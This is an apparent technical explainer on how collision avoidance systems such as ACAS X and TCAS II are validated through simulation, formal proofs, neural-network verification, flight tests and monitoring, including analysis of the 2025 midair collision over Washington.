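| Set | Encounters | Losses of well clear | NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|
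| Air taxis | 3,475,077 | 222,933 (6.4%) | 3,563 (1 in 975) |
| Morning cargo flights | 1,109,599 | 57,851 (5.2%) | 379 (1 in 2,928) |

The two sets use the same recorded traffic and the same definition of an encounter, yet the air taxis were three times as likely to have an NMAC. In the earlier invented example, using the cargo figure would loosen the required risk ratio from about 0.05 to about 0.15. Whether a system is good enough can therefore depend on the assumed routes.

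Adami and colleagues also gave before-and-after counts for four of the 21 air-taxi sets. They did not label the counts, but these are almost certainly NMACs, because an average set had about 170 NMACs and more than 10,000 losses of well clear.

| Day of recorded traffic | Without ACAS Xr | With ACAS Xr | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 163 | 52 | 0.32 |
| 14 January | 274 | 4 | 0.015 |
| 24 January | 196 | 1 | 0.005 |
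| 4 April | 160 | 1 | 0.006 |

Over all four days, the risk ratio is 0.073, but 52 of the 58 remaining NMACs occurred on one day, 11 January. Without that day, the risk ratio is below 0.01. Chance can't explain such a difference if the encounters are independent. They may not be, because air taxis repeatedly fly the same planned routes, and a single badly placed route could produce dozens of nearly identical NMACs. A software fault could also be the cause. Until somebody explains the difference, neither figure is a good estimate of how safe even this early version was.

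Starting all flights together also pairs aircraft that would never have been in the air at the same time, so the encounters can't be used to estimate how often air taxis would meet other traffic. That rate must come from another source.

### Modelling traffic that doesn't exist yet

The NASA-backed study of encounter rates was an attempt to estimate that number for drones. It simulated about 20,000 flights a day, or 26,000 flight hours, across 18 kinds of mission, such as cargo transport, air taxis, fire monitoring and air-quality measurement. The simulated drones flew through recorded traffic operating under visual flight rules on 21 days in 2012.

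The crewed traffic is real, but the drone missions are hypothetical and based on interviews with experts, economic analysis and the wishes of future operators. The study simulated the same drone flights with 21 different days of crewed traffic, so the results show how encounter rates vary with the season and the day of the week, but not how they would vary if operators flew different missions. The study also left out encounters between two drones.

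The crewed half also has a gap in how it represents the most dangerous intruders, aircraft without transponders. Radar usually gives no altitude for these aircraft, so the researchers assigned each one a single cruising altitude, drawn from a distribution they had fitted to data from radars mostly near US borders. In the simulation, these aircraft never climb or descend.

Expert judgment, like planned routes, can substitute for recordings. Stanford researchers developed a method for air taxis in which an expert compares pairs of simulated flight paths and picks the more realistic one. A program infers from these choices which features matter to the expert, then generates more flights with those features. A few minutes of an expert's time can produce a usable model. However, the model is still an informed guess, because the expert has never seen a busy air-taxi network.

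Lincoln Laboratory's collection of encounter models now includes one for air taxis and another for recreational drones, both developed with Stanford. *em overview*, the guide to the collection, requires models to use operational data from real aircraft. The air taxi model cannot fully meet this requirement until many air taxis are flying. Until then, their encounter rates are guesses, and a rate that is wrong by a factor of three makes the required risk ratio wrong by the same factor.

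### Standards and approvals

RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020. In February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) signed a Technical Standard Order that refers to the standard, according to its March status report (FAA, 2026). Such an order sets the minimum performance that manufacturers must show to get equipment approved, but operators still need permission to fly. A companion order covers air-to-air radar, including a class designed to support ACAS Xu (Unmanned Airspace, *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*).

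According to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025), work on ACAS Xr had produced improvements that ACAS Xu should also have, but the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update the ACAS Xu standard. The office offered to list the changes needed.

**ACAS sXu.** The ACAS sXu standard for small drones had been published by October 2024 (RTCA, 2024). At the end of 2025, the FAA was considering whether to refer to RTCA's detect-and-avoid standards in its work on Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, according to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). A different committee wrote the sXu standard.

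**ACAS Xr.** The developers had planned to finish in June 2026, but they had to rework the display symbols and limit RAs close to terrain. EUROCAE, the European standards body, opened consultation on the draft only in March 2026 and closed it in May (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). In June, an FAA status report (2026) still listed the standard without a document number. That month, EUROCAE also opened consultation on a separate standard for transponder surveillance with a simple omnidirectional antenna, which smaller aircraft with Xu or Xr could use (*Open Consultation for ED-355*, 2026).

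Pressure to finish the Xr standard has grown since the 2025 collision over Washington. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB, recommended that RTCA publish it and that the FAA then require the system on all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports. The board's staff noted that proposed legislation would only partly carry this out because it excludes military aircraft, such as the army helicopter in that collision.

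Europe may take a different approach for drones. The European Union regulation that requires TCAS II or ACAS Xa on large aeroplanes exempts uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu still needs to be assessed for its suitability for European detect-and-avoid concepts, according to the European edition of its standard, as reproduced by GlobalSpec. That standard prescribes the algorithm, so a manufacturer mainly has to show that its version gives the expected outputs on about 2,600 test encounters. The planned European standard instead sets performance requirements and lets the manufacturer choose the algorithm. Each new design would then need its own simulation evidence, and the results would depend even more on which encounters and pilot models the regulator accepts.

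## Mathematical proofs, and tests of neural networks that replace the table

A mathematical proof can cover every encounter of a given kind, including those that have never been simulated, but only if its assumptions hold. Proofs usually require more simplifying assumptions than simulations do, such as perfect sensors or an intruder that never turns.

Nobody can prove that ACAS X prevents every NMAC, because in some situations no manoeuvre could take effect in time. Researchers therefore determine when a given advisory is certain to work, and check whether ACAS X gives such an advisory whenever one exists.

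### Proving that an advisory is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden decisions. In their model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the ownship changes only its vertical rate, and ACAS X receives the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

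After an RA to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of normal gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The pilot may also climb harder, so infinitely many paths comply with the RA. None of them is lower than the path of a pilot who does the bare minimum, whose height gain after t seconds is

h(t) = vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches the advised rate

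h(t) = ct − (c − v)²/(2a) from then on

where v is the starting vertical rate, c the advised rate and a the minimum acceleration. The RA is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally.

In an invented example, both aircraft are level, 10,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 11.9 seconds. By then, a pilot who responds at once with the least effort has climbed 258 feet. "Climb" is therefore certain to work if the intruder starts below the ownship or less than 158 feet above it.

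Allowing for reaction time makes the test much stricter, because the proof has to cover any manoeuvre the pilot might make during the delay, up to some limit on acceleration. If the delay is five seconds and the limit is a third of gravity, the pilot could start to dive before obeying "climb", though few real pilots would. The RA is then certain to work only if the intruder starts more than about 410 feet below the ownship.

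The theorem covers any series of advisories in which ACAS X, each time it acts, either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes the safety test, and the pilot responds in any way that complies. Under the theorem, no NMAC occurs, however long the series is. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies each logical step. This protects against mathematical mistakes, but not against wrong assumptions about aircraft.

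They also wrote the safety test in two forms and proved them equivalent. One refers to every future moment, which makes safety easier to prove, and the other is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two forms to show how a safety proof can carry over from one version of a model to another.

### Checking 648 billion states

The group then compared the safety test with the logic table of "run 13", a development version of ACAS X. The table covers 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical rates for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, or about 648 billion combinations in all. A counterexample is a state in which the table's advice fails the test although another advisory would pass.

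Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found 15.2 billion counterexamples with a three-second pilot delay, or 2.3 per cent of all states. The other 97.7 per cent are not all safe, because they include states in which no advisory passes the check. The percentage also depends on which states are counted. A similar check in 2016 covered only the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning that no manoeuvre was needed. It also found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8 per cent of those states.

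Neither percentage measures risk, because both give every state equal weight, no matter how rarely aircraft reach it. In one published counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute.

Many of the counterexamples are also harmless, because the test requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, while ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. In 2016 the group added a weaker test, which an advisory passes if a later advisory can still prevent an NMAC. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14 per cent of states.

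Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one from 2016, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and will meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet above the ownship and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute.

| Advice | Ownship's height gain | Intruder's final height above the ownship's starting level | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|---|
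| None | 660 ft | 100 ft | 560 ft |
| "Do not climb", followed at once | 70 ft | 100 ft | 30 ft |

In a 2016 example, ACAS X advised "do not climb", which would cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) unless a later advisory corrected it. The researchers traced a similar case from 2015 largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began to correct those estimates. The ACAS X team had independently found the 2016 example by simulation, which increases confidence in its simulations.

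In another counterexample, no later advisory could correct the first one. The aircraft were closing slowly, at 90 feet per second, and both were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above the ownship and descending faster. ACAS X issued an advisory to maintain the ownship's descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent it could advise afterwards was 2,500 feet per minute, too slow to stay clear of an intruder descending at 3,000. An immediate "climb" advisory would have prevented the conflict.

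The proved theorem does not guarantee that ACAS X is safe in the states that passed, because the researchers checked only the table's grid points. Between those points ACAS X interpolates, which can produce an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. The researchers also left out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The developers used the counterexamples for stress tests, and discussions of the counterexamples led to design changes.

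### When the intruder manoeuvres

The least realistic assumption is that the intruder keeps flying straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces it with a two-player game. The intruder can change its vertical rate, or in one model its horizontal closing speed, within set limits. The ownship must avoid an NMAC whatever the intruder does, and it chooses its acceleration without knowing the intruder's next choice.

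Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the ownship has a winning strategy if it starts in a suitable region. The result holds only if the intruder's agility is limited, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

The new theorem makes a stronger claim about the intruder than the earlier proof does, but a weaker one about the pilot. The earlier proof shows that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. A winning strategy means only that some response avoids one, and the pilot still has to choose it.

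### Calculating probabilities without sampling

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an NMAC is, without drawing random encounters. The computer takes a model like the one behind the logic table, fixes the advice in each state, and works backwards from closest approach:

probability of an NMAC from a state = Σ (probability of each next state × probability of an NMAC from there)

This includes every chain of events that the model allows, even those too rare to appear in a simulation.

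von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied the method to an early version of ACAS X that they rebuilt from Lincoln Laboratory's publications. In the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was 6.9 in 10,000. When they considered only cases in which the pilot responds at once, it was 2.3 in 100 million, some 30,000 times lower. The pilot model explains much of this gap. A pilot with a first RA has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second, so about 1 per cent still haven't responded after 25 seconds.

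The method also shows which chain of events is most likely to end in an NMAC. For a pilot who responds promptly, that chain began with the ownship 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbing steeply, on course to pass well above it. The intruder then started to climb too, which removed the expected gap. ACAS X told the ownship to descend just as the intruder's climb began to slow, and the aircraft ended up 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure needed such awkward timing.

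They also examined the region just before a collision where ACAS X issues no advisories. The probability of reaching it was at most 0.3 per cent from any starting state. In another check, they found "split" advisories, in which ACAS X issues an RA, withdraws it and soon issues another. The penalties may encourage this, because reversing an RA carried a larger penalty than withdrawing it and issuing a new one in the opposite direction. The optimiser could therefore reduce the penalty by pausing for a second.

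The calculated probabilities are exact only for the model, which divides heights and speeds into a grid. For one version of the logic, the results were:

| Method | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Model checking, coarser grid | 4.85 |
| Model checking, finer grid | 2.90 |
| 38.8 million simulations without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The coarser grid nearly doubled the estimated risk. The grid also affects the design of the logic. When the researchers computed a new table on a finer grid but kept the old penalties, the new table produced more NMACs and fewer alerts. The optimiser had used the extra detail to reduce alerts, so penalties that suit one grid may need adjusting for another.

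A later study, *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), calculated the most likely sequences of events leading to NMACs and to undesirable series of advisories. The researchers confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

### Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu table

The ACAS Xu table for turns is much larger than the tables for climbs and descents because it must describe the horizontal geometry in detail. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid reduced it to 120 million states with five scores each, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The reduced table still takes up over 2 gigabytes.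 Older certified aircraft computers would need it to be below about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table. It takes the seven numbers that describe a situation and returns the five scores. The network has about 600,000 adjustable numbers and needs only 2.4 megabytes.

A network can reproduce the table's scores closely and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and a right turn at 9.9, with higher being better. A network that scores them at 9.9 and 10.0 is off by only 0.1 on each, but it advises the opposite turn. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily in training if they lowered the best score or raised one of the others. When the table's advice was to turn, the resulting network chose the same turn 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared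 with 72 to 74 per cent under ordinary training.

This network was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run for any given situation. Simulations of 10 million encounters gave these results:

| Result | Table | First set of 45 networks | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
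| NMACs | 1,472 | 1,846 | 1,451 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters with a split advisory | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks allowed 25 per cent more NMACs than the table, for two reasons. First, a penalty in the table made some scores jump, and the networks smoothed out the jump. The researchers removed this penalty before training and added it back to the networks' output by formula. Second, the special training had widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so the penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight no longer changed the advice when they should have. Training the networks on the advice that results after those in-flight penalties mostly solved this.

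Julian and colleagues report that the final networks did better than the table on every measure except reversals. The networks had 21 fewer NMACs, but that difference could easily be chance unless the table and the networks failed in nearly all the same encounters. A network can outperform the table it copies because the simulation used the table's value at the nearest grid point, while a network's output varies smoothly between points.

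*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable comparison of five of the 45 public networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that needed a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from different versions of ACAS Xu, since these tables have a much finer grid than the one Julian and colleagues describe. Even so, an average over all states can hide many errors in the states where the advice matters most.

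Boniol and colleagues also show that binary decision diagrams can save memory without a neural network. A diagram stores the advice as a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and merges branches that lead to the same answers. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, with exactly the same advice at every grid point. However, the diagrams don't store the scores, so a system using them can't combine scores for several intruders in the usual way or average scores over uncertain positions, as ACAS X normally does.

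The networks are research models. The ACAS Xu standard uses tables, which Boniol and colleagues describe as certified. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues, some of whom work on ACAS X, mention neural compression only as recent research.

### Proving a property of a network

Reluplex, a program that Stanford researchers published in 2017, can sometimes prove that a network never gives absurd advice within a given range of situations. The user specifies a range of inputs and a requirement for the output, and Reluplex searches the range for an input whose output violates the requirement. If it shows that none exists, the network meets the requirement throughout the range.

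This is possible because the networks consist of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any given set of units that output zero, the network reduces to linear equations.

A hypothetical network has one input, x, the distance to the intruder in thousands of feet, and two units, A = max(0, x − 2) and B = max(0, 3 − x). It advises "clear of conflict" if 2A − B is above zero and a turn otherwise. The property to prove is that it always advises a turn when the intruder is between 1,000 and 2,200 feet away. B is positive throughout this range, so only A needs two cases, one where it is zero and one where it is positive.

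| Case | 2A − B simplifies to | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A off, x from 1 to 2 | x − 3 | −1 |
| A on, x from 2 to 2.2 | 3x − 7 | −0.4 |

Both values are below zero, so the property holds at every distance in the range. If the range extended to 2,400 feet, the second case would reach 0.2, and the solver would return x = 2.4 as a counterexample.

The public ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, and each unit can be on or off, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. Reluplex first solves the equations without the on-or-off rule, then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing.

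Reluplex's developers tested ten properties. The third is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft flying very fast. Reluplex proved this for every network they tried it on, but found counterexamples to two other properties. One of these, the eighth, is that if vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or give none. Boniol and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu table for that situation satisfies this property, so compressing the table into a network may have introduced the error.

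They also found that four of the ten properties fail in some of the tables:

| Properties | Result in the tables |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Fail in three of five |
| 5 and 7 | Fail in two of five |
| 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 | Hold in all five |
| 8 | Holds in the one table to which it applies |

These failures aren't directly comparable with the earlier proofs about the networks, although Boniol and colleagues see a conflict between them. In their original form, properties 1 and 2 concern the score for "clear of conflict", which the diagrams don't store. Properties 5 and 7 fail only in tables used after ACAS Xu has already advised a turn, whereas the 2017 tests used networks for a first advisory. Still, when a table breaks a property, the table may be unsafe or the property may be too broad.

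According to Katz and colleagues, the 45 networks helped start research on neural network verification. They are still a standard test. *MUC-G4* (2025), for example, uses them to test a method for re-verifying a network after it has been compressed. Each of the 45 networks has about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

A correct decision may come too late to prevent a collision. In the third property, each aircraft flies at more than 960 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Proving the property shows that the network doesn't give absurd advice there, but not that the aircraft will miss each other.

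A series of decisions can also fail even if each one satisfies its property. Suppose the property requires a network to advise a turn whenever an intruder is near. The network could advise left one second and right the next, so every decision would satisfy the property but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

Closed-loop reachability analysis follows the consequences of the advice. It divides all situations into small cells and then repeats three steps:

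1. A tool such as Reluplex finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in a cell.
2. The program calculates every position that the aircraft could reach one second later under those advisories.
3. It marks all the cells that contain such positions and continues from there.

If no marked cell overlaps the NMAC zone by the end of the encounter, the network is safe for every starting position considered, within the assumed limits on movement.

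Suppose a cell contains vertical separations of 200 to 250 feet, and an RA adds 20 to 30 feet in a second. If the network gives that RA everywhere in the cell, the next range is 220 to 280 feet. If there is even one point where the network gives no RA, and separation can change by up to 10 feet either way without one, the program has to use 190 to 280 feet. These ranges widen with each step and may eventually include an NMAC that no real flight could reach. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that the network is dangerous. Smaller cells may resolve the question, but they require more computation.

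Julian and Kochenderfer applied this approach in 2019 to networks modelled on ACAS X, some advising climbs and descents and others turns. They proved both kinds safe under strict limits on how the aircraft could move. Under looser limits they found potentially unsafe encounters, which they could remove by changing the cost function so that the networks alerted more readily. Because these were simplified systems, the result supports the method but does not prove that ACAS Xu is safe.

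### Systems that learn by trial and error

The ACAS Xu networks imitate an already optimised table. In deep reinforcement learning, a network instead learns its own strategy by controlling simulated aircraft and receiving rewards for good outcomes. This approach does not need a grid, but Katz and colleagues warn that such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning.

Guo, Brittain and Wei tested one such system in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*. Like a controller, and unlike a last-minute avoidance system, it keeps airliners apart en route by telling them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. In each test, 30 aircraft flew along two crossing routes, and none could turn off its route.

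The researchers extended adaptive stress testing to many aircraft at once. They had a second network control some of the aircraft and rewarded it for bringing them close to others, with the full reward inside three nautical miles. They compared these aircraft with uncooperative ones that changed speed at random. The table gives the number of aircraft per test that came into conflict with another, averaged over 200 tests.

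| Uncooperative aircraft | Trained to cause conflicts | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

One aircraft changing speed at random was enough to cause conflicts. Training made one or two uncooperative aircraft much more disruptive, but it made almost no difference with five. Guo and colleagues then added aircraft that had lost communication and kept a constant speed. In 11 of 12 such combinations, the trained aircraft caused more conflicts than those changing speed at random.

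The trained aircraft also made the system fail indirectly, by causing conflicts between aircraft that were both following its advice. With two trained aircraft, an average of 0.34 aircraft per test were in such conflicts, compared with 0.21 when the two behaved randomly. Unlike the stress tests of ACAS X, this search didn't favour likely behaviour.

In another test, every aircraft followed the system's advice, and a search program changed only the minimum and maximum speeds. With the worst settings it found, an average of 5.4 of the 30 aircraft came into conflict. A system trained under one set of speed limits can therefore fail under another even if every pilot cooperates.

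## Flight tests and records from aircraft in service

Simulations and proofs rely on assumptions about sensors, tracking software and pilots. Engineers can check those assumptions in test flights, with real radio signals and crews, and against records from aircraft in service, which cover many more hours.

### What test flights changed in ACAS Xa

Developers run two kinds of flight test. In a developmental test, crews fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace while engineers record how the system behaves. In an operational evaluation, line pilots fly with the system for months in ordinary traffic.

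The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns, according to Katz and colleagues. It used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. Engineers can, for example, feed a recorded flight into the simulator and check whether the simulator produces the same RA at the same moment. From the flights, the developers also learned pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems to fix.

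These flights could not prove that ACAS Xa was safe enough, and nobody intended them to. They left out the most dangerous encounters, as all test flights must, and there were too few of them. Even if 279 randomly chosen encounters all ended safely, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. By comparison, EUROCONTROL's simulations gave a risk ratio below 0.2 per cent for two equipped aircraft.

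ACAS Xa flew across the United States during the nine-month operational evaluation, which led to updates to the traffic advisory logic and some adjustments to the tracking algorithms. The evaluation was less suited to testing resolution advisories, since only about one US flight in 460 receives one.

TCAS had gone through a similar trial in the 1980s, the Limited Implementation Program. As with ACAS Xa, flying in real traffic exposed problems with surveillance. The trial also led to several changes in alerting, including a higher cut-off near the ground, below which TCAS suppresses alerts. A cut-off of this kind prevented TCAS from issuing an RA before the 2025 collision over Washington.

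### Why tracking faults can stay hidden

ACAS Xa has two main parts. One tracks nearby aircraft, and the other uses the tracks to choose advisories. EUROCONTROL points out that developers tested the advisory part on encounters equivalent to billions of flight hours, but the tracking part on only tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials.

If a tracking fault occurred once in every 100,000 flight hours, a 30,000-hour trial would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. If all the world's jets had the same equipment, the fault would occur about 750 times a year. Most of these occurrences would be harmless because no other aircraft would be dangerously close, but this would also make the fault harder to notice.

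Two such faults appeared in new TCAS II equipment despite careful testing. One involved range tracking and the other hybrid surveillance, in which the system relies partly on ADS-B broadcasts so that it can query other aircraft less often. Finding and correcting the faults took more than 12 months.

Hybrid surveillance is optional in TCAS II, but ACAS Xa requires an extended form of it, which can cut the load that queries place on transponders by more than 90 per cent. ACAS Xa therefore depends more heavily on one of the functions that went wrong. As a safeguard, it runs two trackers in parallel, one using ADS-B reports and the other using transponder replies. It normally uses the ADS-B track, but switches to the other if the two disagree or the ADS-B data are poor.

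EUROCONTROL did not test the final tracking software on European data. It relied on the FAA's validation, Honeywell's tests of earlier versions, and its own simulations of a year of recorded close encounters, which showed no tracking problems. These are reasonable grounds for accepting the design, but manufacturers have some freedom in how they build the surveillance part, so a fault could be specific to one company's equipment. EUROCONTROL therefore wants monitoring to continue for as long as ACAS Xa is in use.

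### What monitoring finds, and where it is blind

TCAS II and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an RA. Ground receivers pick up the reports, and analysts match them with the tracks of nearby aircraft. In the United States, the TCAS Operational Performance Assessment programme does this work. Findings from this and similar programmes showed how controllers and airspace designers can cause TCAS alerts by the way they route traffic, which helped the ACAS X developers remove many unwanted alerts. European monitoring identified the reversal fault before the Überlingen collision, and it also supplies much of the data on whether pilots follow RAs.

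Matching a report to the right aircraft can be difficult. Lincoln Laboratory examined 366 RAs that aircraft broadcast within ten nautical miles of Washington's Reagan National Airport from April 2023 to March 2025. It could confidently identify the intruder in only 123 of them, and it found no matching aircraft for another 128. In 56 of the 123, the intruder was a helicopter.

These numbers come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the collision there on 29 January 2025. The report also shows how misleading RA counts can be. In the five years before the collision, aircraft near the airport received 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. Other records showed frequent close passes between airliners and helicopters:

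| Event near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TAs on airliners caused by a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 5,328 |
| RAs on airliners caused by a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |

All 85 close passes involved arriving airliners. TCAS II gives no RAs near the ground, so conflicts close to the runway didn't appear in the RA data. An FAA safety programme had identified a cluster of RAs near two bridges farther from the airport, but couldn't detect the same problem closer to the airport. TCAS II still gives TAs at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record them for their airlines' monitoring programmes. The regional airline involved in the collision required its pilots to report RAs but not TAs.

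### The collision over Washington

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving to land, collided with an army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet carried TCAS II. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, but its transponder was responding to queries, so the jet's TCAS could track it.

TCAS issued a TA 19 seconds before the collision. The crew heard only "Traffic, traffic" and would have had to look at a display to locate the helicopter. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and manoeuvre. That left 6.5 seconds to spare, but the crew was busy, it was night, and the helicopter was hard to pick out among the city lights. Airline pilots also learn not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. The recordings suggest that the crew saw the helicopter about one second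 before the collision.

TCAS worked as its designers intended, and no RA followed because the jet was too low. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) gives the limits as 900 feet above the ground for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one.

The limits exist because early versions of TCAS gave arriving pilots RAs against aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of those alerts. But as the NTSB notes, nobody adjusted the limits after transponders gained this ability.

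In April 2024, a crew above the limit on approach to the same airport received an alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below and climbing slowly. TCAS then issued an RA to monitor vertical speed, and the pilots adjusted their descent and landed normally. They reported that air traffic control had never warned them about the helicopter.

### Replaying the accident with newer systems

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment and height limits. It used radar data and a more accurate second-by-second reconstruction of the flight paths, and ran each configuration at least 100 times with varying sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored TAs, followed the first RA after five seconds and later ones after three. The reductions below are relative to TCAS II with its present limits.

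| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, present limits | No RA |
| TCAS II on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet, present limits | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

Replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa would not have produced an RA, because the two systems have the same height limits. ACAS Xa would have given the TA eight seconds earlier. ACAS Xr could alert at lower heights, but the draft version gave no alerts below 200 feet, so in some runs it couldn't help either. Lincoln Laboratory expected a much larger benefit if that limit were 100 feet.

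These results are good evidence that the height limits mattered in this accident. They don't show that lower limits would be safer overall, because the laboratory varied only one encounter, which was already known to end in a collision. A fair test of lower limits would also have to include ordinary landings and count the unnecessary RAs pilots would receive close to the ground. The assumption that pilots always follow RAs may also be too optimistic for a crew seconds from landing.

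The NTSB separately simulated a cockpit display that receives ADS-B. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B, but ground stations can relay the radar positions of such aircraft to others. With this display, the jet's crew would have received spoken alerts with the helicopter's direction and distance 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. Earlier field trials had found that traffic alerts made a visual search eight times as effective. But this kind of display doesn't give pilots manoeuvring instructions, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter or decide to act without seeing it.

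The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have shown a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but the tablets' sound was not connected to the pilots' helmets. Pilots from the same battalion told investigators that they didn't watch the tablets on low-level flights along these routes because flying took all their attention. A simulation that assumed the pilots received the warning would have overstated its value.

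### Recommendations and proposed laws

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft of the kinds that already have to carry TCAS, and that airlines retrofit it to existing ones. It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely alert below the current height limits, and to require the change only if so. It also wanted traffic symbols that show which way an aircraft is heading, and spoken TAs that include the aircraft's position.

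Another recommendation was to require ADS-B receivers with audible alerts on every aircraft that flies where broadcasting ADS-B is mandatory. In 2024 the FAA had said it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements, but at the NTSB's hearing on the collision, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring receivers in such airspace.

By September 2026 the FAA still hadn't committed to a rule. That month the NTSB classified 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations as unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B receivers, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. The FAA had pointed to its reviews of helicopter routes and a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. These measures may lower the risk of another such collision, but they don't give pilots a warning in the cockpit.

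Legislators were also considering a requirement. It was still a proposal in late October, according to *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026), an article in favour of ADS-B receivers.

### ACAS Xa in service

ACAS Xa has almost no service record to study. Its standard was ready in 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they couldn't certify for European airspace, and the European Union did not accept ACAS Xa until March 2025. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa system was in use, so any record from airline service was less than a year old at the end of 2026.

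Airlines have also been under little pressure to switch, since no US rule requires them to replace TCAS II with ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped accepting new TCAS designs for certification in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep building existing designs indefinitely. A shortage of parts might eventually force a change.

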